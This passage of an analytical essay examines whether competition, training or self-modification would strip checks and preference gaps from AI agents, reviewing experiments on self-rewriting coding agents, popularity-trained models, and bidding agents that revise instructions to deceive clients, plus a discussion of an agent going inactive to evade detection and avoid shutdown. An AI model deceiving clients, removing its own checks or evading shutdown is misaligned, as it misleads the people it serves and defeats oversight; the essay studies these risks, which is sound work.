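| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The payment rules explain why both markets were so harsh at the start. In the market that charged for errors, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the first generation was right 37% of the time. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt after five rounds. Even at the final average of 160 tokens, it would have lost 60 units a round.

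Answers in the neutral condition became longer and more accurate. These changes were not statistically significant, but the rewriting itself may have favoured such answers. Compared with the neutral condition, selection explains the high accuracy in the market where errors were expensive, and the low accuracy and low token use in the other market. It doesn't clearly explain the rise in token use where errors were expensive, because 443 tokens was not significantly more than the neutral condition's 383.

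The most important result is the fall in accuracy to 10%, which happened even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. A language model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so when the market selected for short answers, accuracy fell too. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the model rather than the market. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, the entire final population descended from one of the original 20 agents.

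Where errors were expensive, the surviving prompts included "Double-check your calculations". Where tokens were expensive, one surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory".

Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test vetoes, but their experiment suggests how a market could remove a veto even if nobody objected to it. A reviewer that has to approve each action uses tokens and time. If customers choose agents for speed or low cost and can't tell which actions the reviewer prevented, agents with lighter reviews will make more money. The instruction to double-check is a simple check of this sort, and it appeared in the market that penalized mistakes.

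The researchers didn't apply both rules at once. If they had, a check of this kind that used 100 tokens would have cost 100 units. With a fine of 500 units for each error, the check would have needed to prevent an error in at least one out of five answers to be worthwhile. A larger fine would justify a check that prevented errors less often.

This pressure would not affect every kind of veto. A preference gap in a model's weights may need no extra tokens, so a charge for tokens would not select against it unless it occurred alongside something more expensive. The experiment also used a single model and an arithmetic task, where long reasoning helps a great deal. Its token market was unusual in paying as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems limit or charge for tokens, but that agents that perform poorly are less likely to succeed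 where somebody verifies the work. The danger is greatest in jobs where the work cannot be verified or nobody checks it.

### Winning over an audience

In the token market, quality collapsed because customers ignored it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied customers who pay attention but can be misled. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same two models that later learned preference gaps through DReST, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another language model played 20 people choosing between them. El and Zou trained the writing model on whichever version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

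A separate model then looked for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product. Across the two writing models and five kinds of harm, the harmful content became more common under both training methods in nine of ten cases.

The increases happened even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Such an instruction is similar to a veto but weaker, and training for popularity made it less effective.

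The effects vary a lot in size. After the second kind of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the original model about 56% of the time, and the share containing misrepresentations rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Qwen's social media posts won about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. With a different simulated audience, populism and misrepresentation still increased on average, but disinformation in elections did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

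Like the simulated shoppers, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But the results don't establish that dishonesty caused the gains. After training, Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentations but hardly sold any better. The simulated audience also couldn't check facts, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications.

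The experiment also makes developer selection harder to separate from market selection. If a developer trains its models on customers' choices, it builds the market's preferences into the weights. A developer can still refuse to allow such training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though the company had no comparable rule for sales or social media.

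### When markets reward good judgement

All these arguments assume that competition favours whoever performs better by the market's standard. Economists have tried to prove this and found that whether it holds depends on what people can trade.

Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) begins with firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. If two owners are equally patient and one's firm consistently earns a higher return, that firm drives the other out, which is close to what Alchian expected. But as a successful firm grows, its output changes prices, and a different technology may become more profitable. The economy can therefore cycle without ever reaching an efficient state.

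Outside investors weaken the result further. If they all have accurate expectations, they never fund an inferior firm, so the market has none to eliminate. If some are mistaken, they may keep one in business, and Blume and Easley give examples in which the mistaken investors grow richer and continue funding it. An AI company with loyal backers could keep selling its agent for years, whether that agent is slow and careful or reckless.

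The same question arises for investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that the answer depends on whether markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible future event. In a complete market, a trader's survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth.

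A coin-tossing example shows why. Suppose Ann correctly believes that a coin is fair, while Bob thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. Both bet all their money on every toss, splitting it between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Each head multiplies Bob's wealth relative to Ann's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One head and one tail together therefore reduce his relative wealth to 96% of what it was. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it has fallen to 13% of its starting value.

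This can fail in an incomplete market. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes optimists who bid up the price of an asset until accurate traders prefer to spend their money now. That choice is sensible, but it means the accurate traders save less, and the optimists outlast them. Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*, likewise found that such markets select for a range of beliefs, however patient the traders are.

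Maximising expected profit can also reduce a firm's chance of survival. The survey cites work by Dutta and Radner, who found that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends keep only limited reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Similarly, a gambler who can repeatedly bet at even odds on an event with a 60% chance maximises expected wealth by staking everything each time, but has only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds. The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth, is to stake 20% of current wealth each time. A subagent that vetoed larger bets would reduce the agent's gains in most rounds but keep it from going bankrupt.

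### What AI customers can't buy

AI markets probably resemble the incomplete case, although this is a judgement by analogy. In a complete market, a customer could buy a claim that paid out if an agent without a certain veto caused damage three years from now. Such claims would be cheaper for agents with good vetoes, so customers would be willing to pay more for those agents. In practice, contracts about what happens inside a model are hard to write, and some of the people an agent could harm are not party to the sale. Much of the risk of removing a veto therefore has no price, even though the savings appear on the next bill.

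If so, the economic theory gives only limited support to the idea that markets will favour agents that make better decisions, and even less to the idea that they will favour decisive ones. All the investors in Blume and Easley's theorem on complete markets have utility functions, so the theorem doesn't compare them with a committee. It does show that attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives in those markets.

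Missing markets also affect how much a veto-based agent loses. John and David kept their mushroom pizza only because the dealer would not swap it directly for pepperoni. When more trades are available, a committee less often has to pass through a step that one member dislikes. Gaps in the market therefore increase the losses from vetoes, and they also make it less certain that competition will remove the agents that suffer those losses.

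## The case that agents would reshape themselves

An agent might drop its vetoes without any push from developers or customers, because it could work out what it loses by keeping them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that systems which improve themselves converge on the kind of agent economists describe, one with a utility function. Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk* why this could happen before any rival forced it. Markets and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but a self-improving AI can examine its own design, look for every weakness that anyone might ever exploit, and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix. The incentive is large, because an improvement made today benefits the agent for the rest of its existence.

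Omohundro also remarked that collective agents often behave irrationally because of conflict between parts that are each rational on their own. But his example of a weakness is a traveller with circular preferences between three cities, who wastes time and energy driving from one to the next. John and David's preferences aren't circular, so an agent like them wouldn't find a money pump in its design, though it would find gains it had passed up.

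### Two offers and a pepper

Suppose an agent has two subagents, Alice and Bob, who each own some peppers and mushrooms. One offer would cost Alice 1 pepper and give Bob 2 mushrooms. Another would give Alice 3 peppers and cost Bob 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the agent ends the day with what it had in the morning. They could have accepted both:

| Step | Alice's peppers | Bob's peppers | Bob's mushrooms |
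|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Accept the second offer | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| Alice gives Bob a pepper | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Each would then be a pepper better off. The rankings alone don't determine how to share the surplus, so Alice and Bob also need some idea of a fair split.

Alice and Bob can sometimes gain by agreeing in advance, even if they can't pay each other. Suppose they both know that a fair coin will decide which of two offers arrives. Heads gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and tails does the reverse. If they wait for the coin, whoever stands to lose a dollar will veto the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

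The strongest version of the argument covers more than these particular deals. If both subagents want more resources, and an outsider can easily point to a way for both to get more, a sufficiently capable pair will find that way or one at least as good. If they can't make side payments, they will make an agreement in advance. Anyone who expects the vetoes to keep costing the agent money has to explain why Alice and Bob wouldn't notice the better option.

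The parts of many composite systems never notice deals that would benefit them. The pancreas and the thalamus both use the body's energy, but they don't bargain over it. Traders in financial markets also miss gains they could have made together. These cases show that a composite can last a long time without bargaining, but they are weak evidence about an agent that can read its own code and recognise a good deal as easily as a person can.

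Still, neither deal requires Alice or Bob to give up a veto for good. Both would vote for the whole package, but they have to do so before the offers arrive instead of voting on each offer separately.

### Planning with the gaps left open

If voting on whole plans is enough, an agent that follows a rule like Thornley's or Petersen's could get the gains without changing its preferences.

The person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album illustrates Thornley's rule, the Caprice Rule. If they own the egg and a dollar, they can swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but together the swaps lose them a dollar. The rule blocks the second swap because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they turned down earlier. They keep the album, which is no sacrifice because they never preferred the egg to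 it.

The rule never forces an agent that knows what is coming to choose something it likes less than an option the rule excludes. Suppose the rule excludes option B because B is worse than an earlier option A, and the only other option left is C, which is worse than B. Then C is worse than A as well. Since everything ahead was worse than A, an agent that could reason backwards from the end would have taken A when it had the chance.

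*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that no series of known trades can force an agent into a sure loss as long as its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. This holds even if the agent looks only one step ahead. Such an agent could still wander into a loss, as the owner of the egg might, or miss a gain, and it has to plan to rule out both.

Petersen considers agents that replan at every step, agents that work backwards from predictions of their own later choices, and agents that pick a plan at the outset and stick to it. Under his rule, none of them ends up following a plan that is worse than another available plan. The proof for agents that replan assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards, but the proof for agents that work backwards doesn't need this assumption. Petersen also shows that agents that work backwards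 do need his rule, because they can miss a sure gain under an older, simpler rule for incomplete preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell argued that agents with preference gaps play strictly worse strategies than they need to. According to Petersen, the disagreement arises because they assume that their agent looks only one step ahead and that it leaves its default option only for something it prefers.

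The second assumption makes a big difference when the dealer offers to swap John and David's mushroom pizza for anchovy, and later anchovy for pepperoni. Petersen's agent rejects the plan of keeping the mushroom, because both members prefer pepperoni. The rule allows either anchovy or pepperoni, because there is a preference gap between them. The agent may stop at anchovy, which leaves John worse off than he was with mushroom. A committee that gave John a real veto would never approve that plan. So Petersen's agent keeps its preference gaps, but it isn't fully veto-based, because it gives no special protection to the status quo.

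### Whether foresight closes the gaps

An agent could keep the gaps in its preferences and still end up acting as if it had none, because after enough choices, its earlier decisions might leave it too few acceptable options to act otherwise. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

He replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. The mule picks a direction arbitrarily and then carries out its plan. Once it starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay to water.

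The mule may also meet options it never imagined. Petersen proves that if these options lead only to outcomes it already knew about, its choice stays as arbitrary as before. New outcomes can narrow the choice, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the mule can compare any two bales and any two buckets, but never a bale with a bucket. However many of each turn up, the choice between the best bale and the best bucket remains arbitrary. Petersen notes that his argument about foreseen choices, unlike these results, is conceptual and not a formal proof.

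In the discussion beneath *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this puts all the trammelling at the start. The agent picks a plan arbitrarily, then behaves as though it had complete preferences. If nobody presses its off switch in that plan, the agent might actively prevent people from pressing it. Petersen answered that the agent's attitude before it chooses is what matters. If several plans are acceptable, it has no reason to shift the odds from one to another, and Thornley's proposal adds further rules about how it then acts. Petersen hadn't yet worked out exactly how those rules combine with his own.

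Wentworth's objection gets stronger as plans get longer. A plan that covers hundreds of uncertain offers in effect sets how much John may lose so that David can gain. Someone who watched the agent follow such a plan might well think it was a decisive agent.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an agent's first step can become predictable when it leads to a better option later. Petersen's agent has a gap between mushroom and anchovy pizza, but it always swaps mushroom for anchovy because the swap leads to pepperoni. The three toppings could instead be an agent running, the same agent shut down, and the agent running again in better conditions. That agent might arrange to go inactive for a while to avoid detection and reactivate later. The participant expected a capable agent that refused such detours to notice what it was missing and modify itself. Petersen replied, correctly,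 that the agent could still end up with either of the last two options. But its first step is no longer arbitrary, and that step may be what matters for an off switch.

### One agent or several parties

This exchange reflects a disagreement about what a preference gap is. Wentworth pictures subagents who can trade. In the shutdown case, one would prefer that people press the button and the other that they don't. The two might agree to have it pressed when that is especially valuable to the first, and left alone when that is especially valuable to the second. He expects a single agent with the same gaps to commit in advance to the same pattern, though he says he has never worked through the maths.

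Petersen asks for an example of a commitment that the agent itself would prefer, not just one that imaginary negotiators would sign. He doesn't think there can be one, because an agent that uses his rule already follows a plan that no other plan beats.

In the coin-toss example, a plan to accept either offer is better on average for both Alice and Bob, so a single agent that combined their preferences would also choose it, without changing what it wants. The difference between such an agent and two separate parties appears once every gain on which both sides agree has been taken. If Alice is a separate party, she may worry that Bob will get his way in later decisions, and she can gain from a contract that guarantees her a share, but a single agent with a gap in its preferences contains nobody who needs that guarantee.

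Which picture fits probably depends on the agent's design. A team of models with separate instructions could bargain as Wentworth describes. A preference gap in one model's weights looks more like Petersen's case, so the argument that the agent would remove it is much weaker.

Part of Omohundro's argument supports Petersen here. Omohundro expects agents to guard their goals, because a future version with different goals would work against what the agent wants now. Filling a gap changes what an agent wants. If the pizza agent came to rank anchovy above pepperoni, it would sacrifice John's interests for David's, and its present preferences give it no reason to do that. Omohundro allows for exceptions, however. An agent might deliberately acquire a taste for costly revenge and let others see it, since the threat would deter attacks. An agent could fill a gap for a similar reason, for instance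 if rivals had learned that they could make it stall.

### What a rewrite requires

Even subagents who would gain from a deal need several things before they can make it, including foresight. If Alice accepts the first offer and the second never arrives, she has lost a pepper and gained nothing.

The subagents also need a way to hold each other to the deal, because once the coin has landed, the loser could save a dollar by vetoing. Two people would need a contract or a great deal of trust, but subagents in the same program could rewrite the voting rule before the toss so that neither can back out, which may be easier. But if they can rewrite the rule once, they can do it again, so they also have to decide who may change it afterwards.

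Different beliefs can also prevent a deal. With a million dollars at stake, both agents would accept the coin flip under almost any beliefs about the coin. Suppose instead that the winner gets $3 and the loser pays $2. If both think the coin is fair, each expects to gain 50 cents. If each thinks the other has a 65% chance of winning, each expects to lose 25 cents, and both refuse.

Finally, the agent needs permission to change itself, or at least access. It can edit a voting rule in a text file if its operator lets it write to the file. To remove a preference gap from its own weights, it would probably need a training run. Omohundro thought such barriers would fail against a capable agent, which would treat them as problems to solve. If it were forbidden to change its own code, it might build a second agent to do the computation, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one. He called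 trying to block every such route hopeless. But his argument assumes the agent as a whole already wants the change. A subagent whose veto also covers changes to the voting rule can block such a change, and will do so unless the new arrangement is at least as good for it.

An agent might have good reason to block its own improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable predecessor for the same reasons it threatens people. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger one and gives it a copy of its own goal. If the goal counts only the clips that each machine makes itself, the two are competitors, and the newer machine has reason to eliminate the older one.

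Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. If it recognises the danger before it knows how to align a successor, it will not improve itself. He expects this order to be common, since human-level intelligence has been enough to recognise the problem but not to solve it. An arms race could still push reluctant AIs into improving themselves, but he suggests that they would find it easier than people do to cooperate in avoiding one.

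Salib's argument is about gains in capability, so it applies less strongly to vetoes, since an agent can change its voting rule without becoming more capable. But the subagents face a similar trust problem, because each has to predict what the rewritten agent will do once nobody can stop it. Salib's argument also concerns what an AI would choose for itself, and an agent whose developer tells it to rewrite its code may never face that choice.

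### Agents that rewrite their own code

All the systems built so far work under such instructions. Several are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The experiment began with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that gave it tools. The agent could edit the program but not the model. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, usually one with a high score and few offspring. The parent studied the records of its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system then tested the copy and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

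On SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, the score rose from 20% for the original agent to 50% for the best one. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also started to make several attempts at a task and use another model to choose the best one. So self-modification can add a check as well as remove one, at least when the check improves the score.

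This mixes planning and selection. Each change comes from an agent reasoning about its own failures, but the archive contains many agents, and the ones that score well leave more copies. That meets Lewontin's conditions. It is also close to breeding, because the researchers chose the tests and the agents couldn't change how the system picked parents. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that if the tests leave out safety, such behaviour could get worse with each generation.

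A later system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also let agents edit the procedure that proposes the changes. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. They developed these improvements while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and the improvements also helped with grading maths solutions. The tests stayed fixed, as did the method of selecting parents in the main experiments. The researchers say their results don't yet show self-accelerating improvement.

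In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let part of the test evolve too. Alongside the coding agent, their system develops a reviewer that grades the agent's work and so helps decide which versions to build on. At certain points, a new reviewer can replace the old one, but only if it does better on a fixed set of patches that have already been accepted or rejected. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks it hadn't seen, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search without an evolving reviewer.

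Iacob and colleagues also rewarded new reviewers of scientific papers for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewers were as strict with machine-written papers as with human ones. A check can therefore become stricter as a system improves itself, provided somebody rewards strictness. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), Iacob explains that such an agent stops improving once it reaches the limit of what its test can measure.

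A veto that doesn't affect the score is less secure. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) examines which parts of an agent's code survive when a language model keeps rewriting it. The researchers marked the code so that they could recognise copies, without telling the model. The model tended to delete whatever looked arbitrary. Of 68 accepted edits, 20 removed an index table that carried a mark. When a comment explained where the table came from, only 6 of 50 edits removed it. A veto whose purpose isn't obvious from the code could disappear in the same way, without any bargain and without anyone deciding that the agent would be better off without it. A short explanation beside the veto might be an easy way to protect it.

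Useless or harmful parts can also last a long time. The same paper cites work by Roesner and Kohno in which a poisoned component persisted for 8 to 21 generations in the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. A veto's survival for a few generations is therefore weak evidence that it is useful.

### Learning from a lost bid

These coding systems improve by testing many copies, but other agents change themselves as they go. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent was the first software agent to rewrite its own tools continuously while it worked. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues studied a similar kind of change in agents that rewrote their own instructions in a competitive setting.

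Two agents bid for a contract. Each has a private profile that sets out its real abilities, costs and limits. A third model, GPT-4o, plays the client and chooses a winner based on what the bidders say, without seeing the profiles. After one session, an agent reflects on what happened and revises its own instructions. GPT-4o also acts as an auditor that sees the profiles and looks for false claims.

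The researchers tried this with six models and 50 contracts. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Share of bids won, before → after | Share of turns with deception, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
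| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

Every model won more often and deceived in more of its turns. Much of the deception looks deliberate. When the agents reflected without any guidance about honesty, Gemini explicitly decided to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%.

This is closer to what Omohundro had in mind than the coding experiments are. A single agent worked out why it had lost the contract and changed itself, without copies competing or anyone breeding from the winners. But the pressure still came from the rival bidder and the client, so the agent wasn't searching for weaknesses that no competitor had yet exploited.

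Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals can't displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish that, because each agent revised its instructions only once. Before the revision, the agents had already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so the revision mostly changed how much they deceived. It weakened a norm of honesty that the score didn't reward, which is a reason to worry about vetoes that the score doesn't reward either. But a subagent with a veto over new instructions could have refused the edit, which a norm can't do.

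The researchers also told some agents to favour truthful strategies when they revised their instructions. Gemini then won every contract, so winning didn't require more deception. But the guidance only partly worked. Gemini and Kimi deceived in about 40% of turns, fewer than without guidance, yet the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, up from fewer than four. The honest strategies also won less often on new contracts. On nine of these, Qwen won 67% of the time with a strategy it had developed under the honesty guidance, and every time with one it had developed when told to deceive.

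## How much a veto costs an AI system and when it pays

The arguments for selection are mostly about the gains that a veto blocks, but a veto also blocks losses. Veto-based agents will do worse in competition only if the blocked gains are larger than the blocked losses, and only then do developers, customers and agents have a reason to drop the veto.

*The Calculus of Consent*, by the economists Buchanan and Tullock, distinguishes two costs that a person faces when a group decides. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting enough members to agree, and they rise with the share of the group that has to consent. External costs are what a person suffers from decisions he would have blocked if he could. They fall as the required share rises and are lowest under unanimity. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that a rational person would always choose unanimity if there were no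 decision costs. The next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, points out that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision costs are considered. The best rule is the one with the smallest total cost, and it may lie anywhere between dictatorship and unanimity.

John and David's pizza committee shows both costs. David's veto stops John from replacing his anchovy pizza with pepperoni, but their vetoes can also leave them both stuck with mushroom. A committee of programs can vote much faster than people can, which lowers decision costs and favours unanimity. But an agent may take hundreds of actions an hour, so even a small cost per action adds up.

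Buchanan and Tullock wrote about members who want different things. A veto can also catch mistakes among members who all want the same thing, and most of the evidence on AI systems concerns this kind of veto.

### An illustration with three checkers

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 95% of the actions an agent proposes are good and 5% are bad. A good action gains 1 and a bad one loses L. A checker approves 90% of the good actions and mistakenly approves 30% of the bad ones, and checkers make their mistakes independently. With one checker, the average result per proposal is

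0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.3 × L = 0.855 − 0.015L

If three checkers each have a veto, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and a bad one with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. The table compares this with some alternatives.

| Rule | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 100% | 0.95 − 0.05L |
| One checker | 90% | 30% | 0.855 − 0.015L |
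| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% | 0.923 − 0.0108L |
| All three must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% | 0.693 − 0.00135L |

Compared with a single checker, three vetoes lose about 0.162 per proposal in gains from good actions and prevent about 0.01365L in losses from bad ones, where L is the number of good actions whose gain one bad action wipes out. The vetoes do better once L exceeds about 12. When L is 5, a single checker yields a net gain of 0.78 per proposal and three vetoes yield 0.686. When L is 30, the single checker yields 0.405 and the vetoes yield 0.652.

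A developer with three checkers could also let the majority decide. Majority voting beats a single checker whatever L is, because it approves more good actions and fewer bad ones. Vetoes do better than majority voting only when L exceeds about 24, so a developer might replace vetoes with majority voting and keep all three checkers.

An agent with one checker loses money on average once L exceeds 57, and an agent with a majority rule does so once L exceeds about 85, but an agent with three vetoes is worth running until L reaches 513. At L = 100, every faster agent in the table would lose money, so a veto-based agent would face no competition from them.

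The table leaves out the time and computation that the checkers use. If each check reduced the payoff by 0.02, the three vetoes would beat a single checker only when L was above about 15, instead of 12.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general version for two checkers in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). An organisation rejects more good projects if both checkers must approve, and accepts more bad ones if either can approve alone. Neither arrangement is always better. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they extended the analysis to committees of any size and examined how many members should have to approve a project when evaluating projects is expensive.

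### When checkers share their mistakes

The illustration depends heavily on the checkers making independent mistakes. If a bad action that gets past one checker always gets past the other two, the vetoes still block good actions but prevent no additional harm. The result is then 0.693 − 0.015L, which is worse than the result with a single checker, however large L is.

If the checkers instead share a verdict on half of the bad actions and judge all other actions independently, bad actions get through about 16% of the time instead of 2.7%. L then has to exceed about 24 before the vetoes beat one checker. If the checkers also share a verdict on half of the good actions, the threshold returns to 12, but the vetoes make only half as much difference, whether L is above or below it.

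AI checkers share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one item in the whole test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Buying checkers from different developers helps only somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and the average between different models was still 0.24.

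Real checkers may also be more lenient than the ones in the illustration. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A weak form of veto, which rejected an item if at least four models objected, still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

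### Who suffers the loss

So far L has stood for the whole loss from a bad action, but the people who decide whether to keep a veto may bear only part of it. Suppose L is 30, with 5 falling on the customer and 25 on people who never bought the agent. If we count everyone's losses, three vetoes are clearly better than one checker. But the customer gets 0.78 per proposal from an agent with one checker and only 0.686 from one with three vetoes, so the customer will buy the faster agent with one checker.

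If the whole loss fell on the customer, he would have reason to pay for the vetoes, provided he knew how often they prevented harm. If it fell on the developer, through refunds, a damaged reputation or legal liability, the developer would have reason to keep vetoes that customers found annoying. If it fell on outsiders, neither would have much reason to keep the vetoes, so a market can remove a veto even when it saves more than it costs.

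Unanimity doesn't solve this problem by itself. In Buchanan and Tullock's analysis, a veto protects members of the group but not outsiders. A composite agent protects outsiders only if one of its subagents cares what happens to them.

### Teams with a supervisor

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In one structure, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In another, a supervising agent divided up the work and checked the results before combining them. This comparison is relevant to a single reviewer's veto over other agents' work, but the supervisor could also change the work, which a reviewer with only a veto can't do.

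Every system had the same budget of reasoning tokens, so a team had fewer left for the task after using some to coordinate. A supervised team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

Averaged over six sets of tasks, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, the supervised team 46.3% and the unsupervised team 37.0%. Supervision therefore recovered most of the success lost by splitting the work, but it didn't make the team better than one agent. The researchers also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in unsupervised teams and 4.4-fold in supervised ones. Those figures come from an analysis of how the agents worked through the tasks, and the teams differed much less in how many tasks they completed. Error growth had no significant effect on success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

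The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations at the same time, and the supervised team succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In a Minecraft planning task, supervision cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. The supervised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the only necessary work.

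The most reliable pattern was that teams stopped helping once one agent could do about 45% of the tasks alone. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the leaders. If the pattern still holds, better models will leave fewer tasks on which a team improves accuracy enough to justify its cost. A reviewer would then be worth its cost only if it prevented rare but serious mistakes, which count the same as any other failure on these benchmarks.

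Larger teams are also disproportionately slow. A team of six would need about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157, according to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a higher limit on team size for agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though total use kept rising as the team grew. Neither result shows how many turns or tokens an additional veto would add, since most of the added agents were workers.

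### Debating until everyone agrees

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tests a stricter rule. Three copies of a language model, each playing a different expert, discussed a question. Under one rule the discussion ended when a majority agreed on an answer, and under another only when all three did. In a third setup, the agents took an ordinary vote after three rounds of discussion. The unanimity rule lets any agent delay an answer, so the experiment bears on vetoes over conclusions, among agents that share the goal of answering correctly.

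The table shows results for a small and a large version of Llama 3. MMLU tests general knowledge, MuSR consists of murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. The MMLU and MuSR scores are percentages of correct answers, and the SQuAD 2.0 score includes partial credit for partly correct ones.

| Test and model size | Ordinary vote | Majority agreement | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
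| MMLU, small | 53.3 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| MMLU, large | 75.5 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| MuSR, small | 55.2 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| MuSR, large | 59.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0, small | 56.2 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, large | 69.5 | 58.2 | 56.7 |

The difference between voting and unanimity on the murder mysteries is weak evidence that vetoes hurt performance much, because majority agreement did just as badly as unanimity and the gap disappeared with the larger model, which followed the instructions better. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because those rules differ only in how many agents must agree. Their scores are never more than two points apart, and most of the differences are well within the variation between repeated runs.

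Unanimity took longer than the majority rule. On MMLU, 80% of discussions under the majority rule ended in the first round, compared with 59.5% under unanimity. Discussions took an average of about 1.7 rounds under unanimity and about 1.3 under the majority rule. After five rounds, 2.67% of discussions under unanimity still had no agreement, compared with 0.5% under the majority rule.

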